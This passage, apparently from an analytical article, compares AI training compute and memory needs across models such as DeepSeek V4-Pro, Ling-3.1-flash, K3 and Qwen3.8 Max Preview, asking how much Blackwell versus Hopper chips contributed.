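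Faster chips still matter a great deal to a company that cannot get many chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in just under two months. If it trained V4-Pro on about 2,250 GB200s for two and a half months, its training compute rose about fourfold. Faster chips contributed a factor of 2.5, the longer run contributed 1.4, and the extra chips contributed only 1.1. On a logarithmic scale, the new hardware generation accounts for about two-thirds of the increase, compared with roughly a quarter among the world's largest models. But the increase took 16 months, while training compute at the frontier grows about fourfold every 12 months, so Blackwell did not push DeepSeek's compute above the usual trend.

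None of the four pairs can isolate an effect of chip design, because none holds compute, data and methods constant. The evidence is weakest for the smaller models. Ling-3.1-flash, for example, can be served without a large scale-up domain. Ant compressed most of the model to four bits per parameter, which cut its weights from about 534 GB to 292 GB, after which the model ran on four Hopper chips instead of eight.

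K3 fits the memory argument better. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would need 2.8 TB in FP8, which would fill more than four H100 servers but only about a fifth of a GB200 rack. The rack could have made reinforcement learning on such a large model much faster, as Nesov's argument predicts. Moonshot also reduced its memory needs through software, with a new attention design that it says cuts the KV cache by up to 75 per cent.

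Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max Preview could provide a better comparison because, at 2.4 trillion parameters, it is nearly as large as K3. Alibaba said it planned to publish the weights, according to NDTV. If they have a Hopper fingerprint, that would show that a developer could start training a model of this size without Blackwell. Differences in size would then affect a comparison with K3 much less than they affect the other comparisons.
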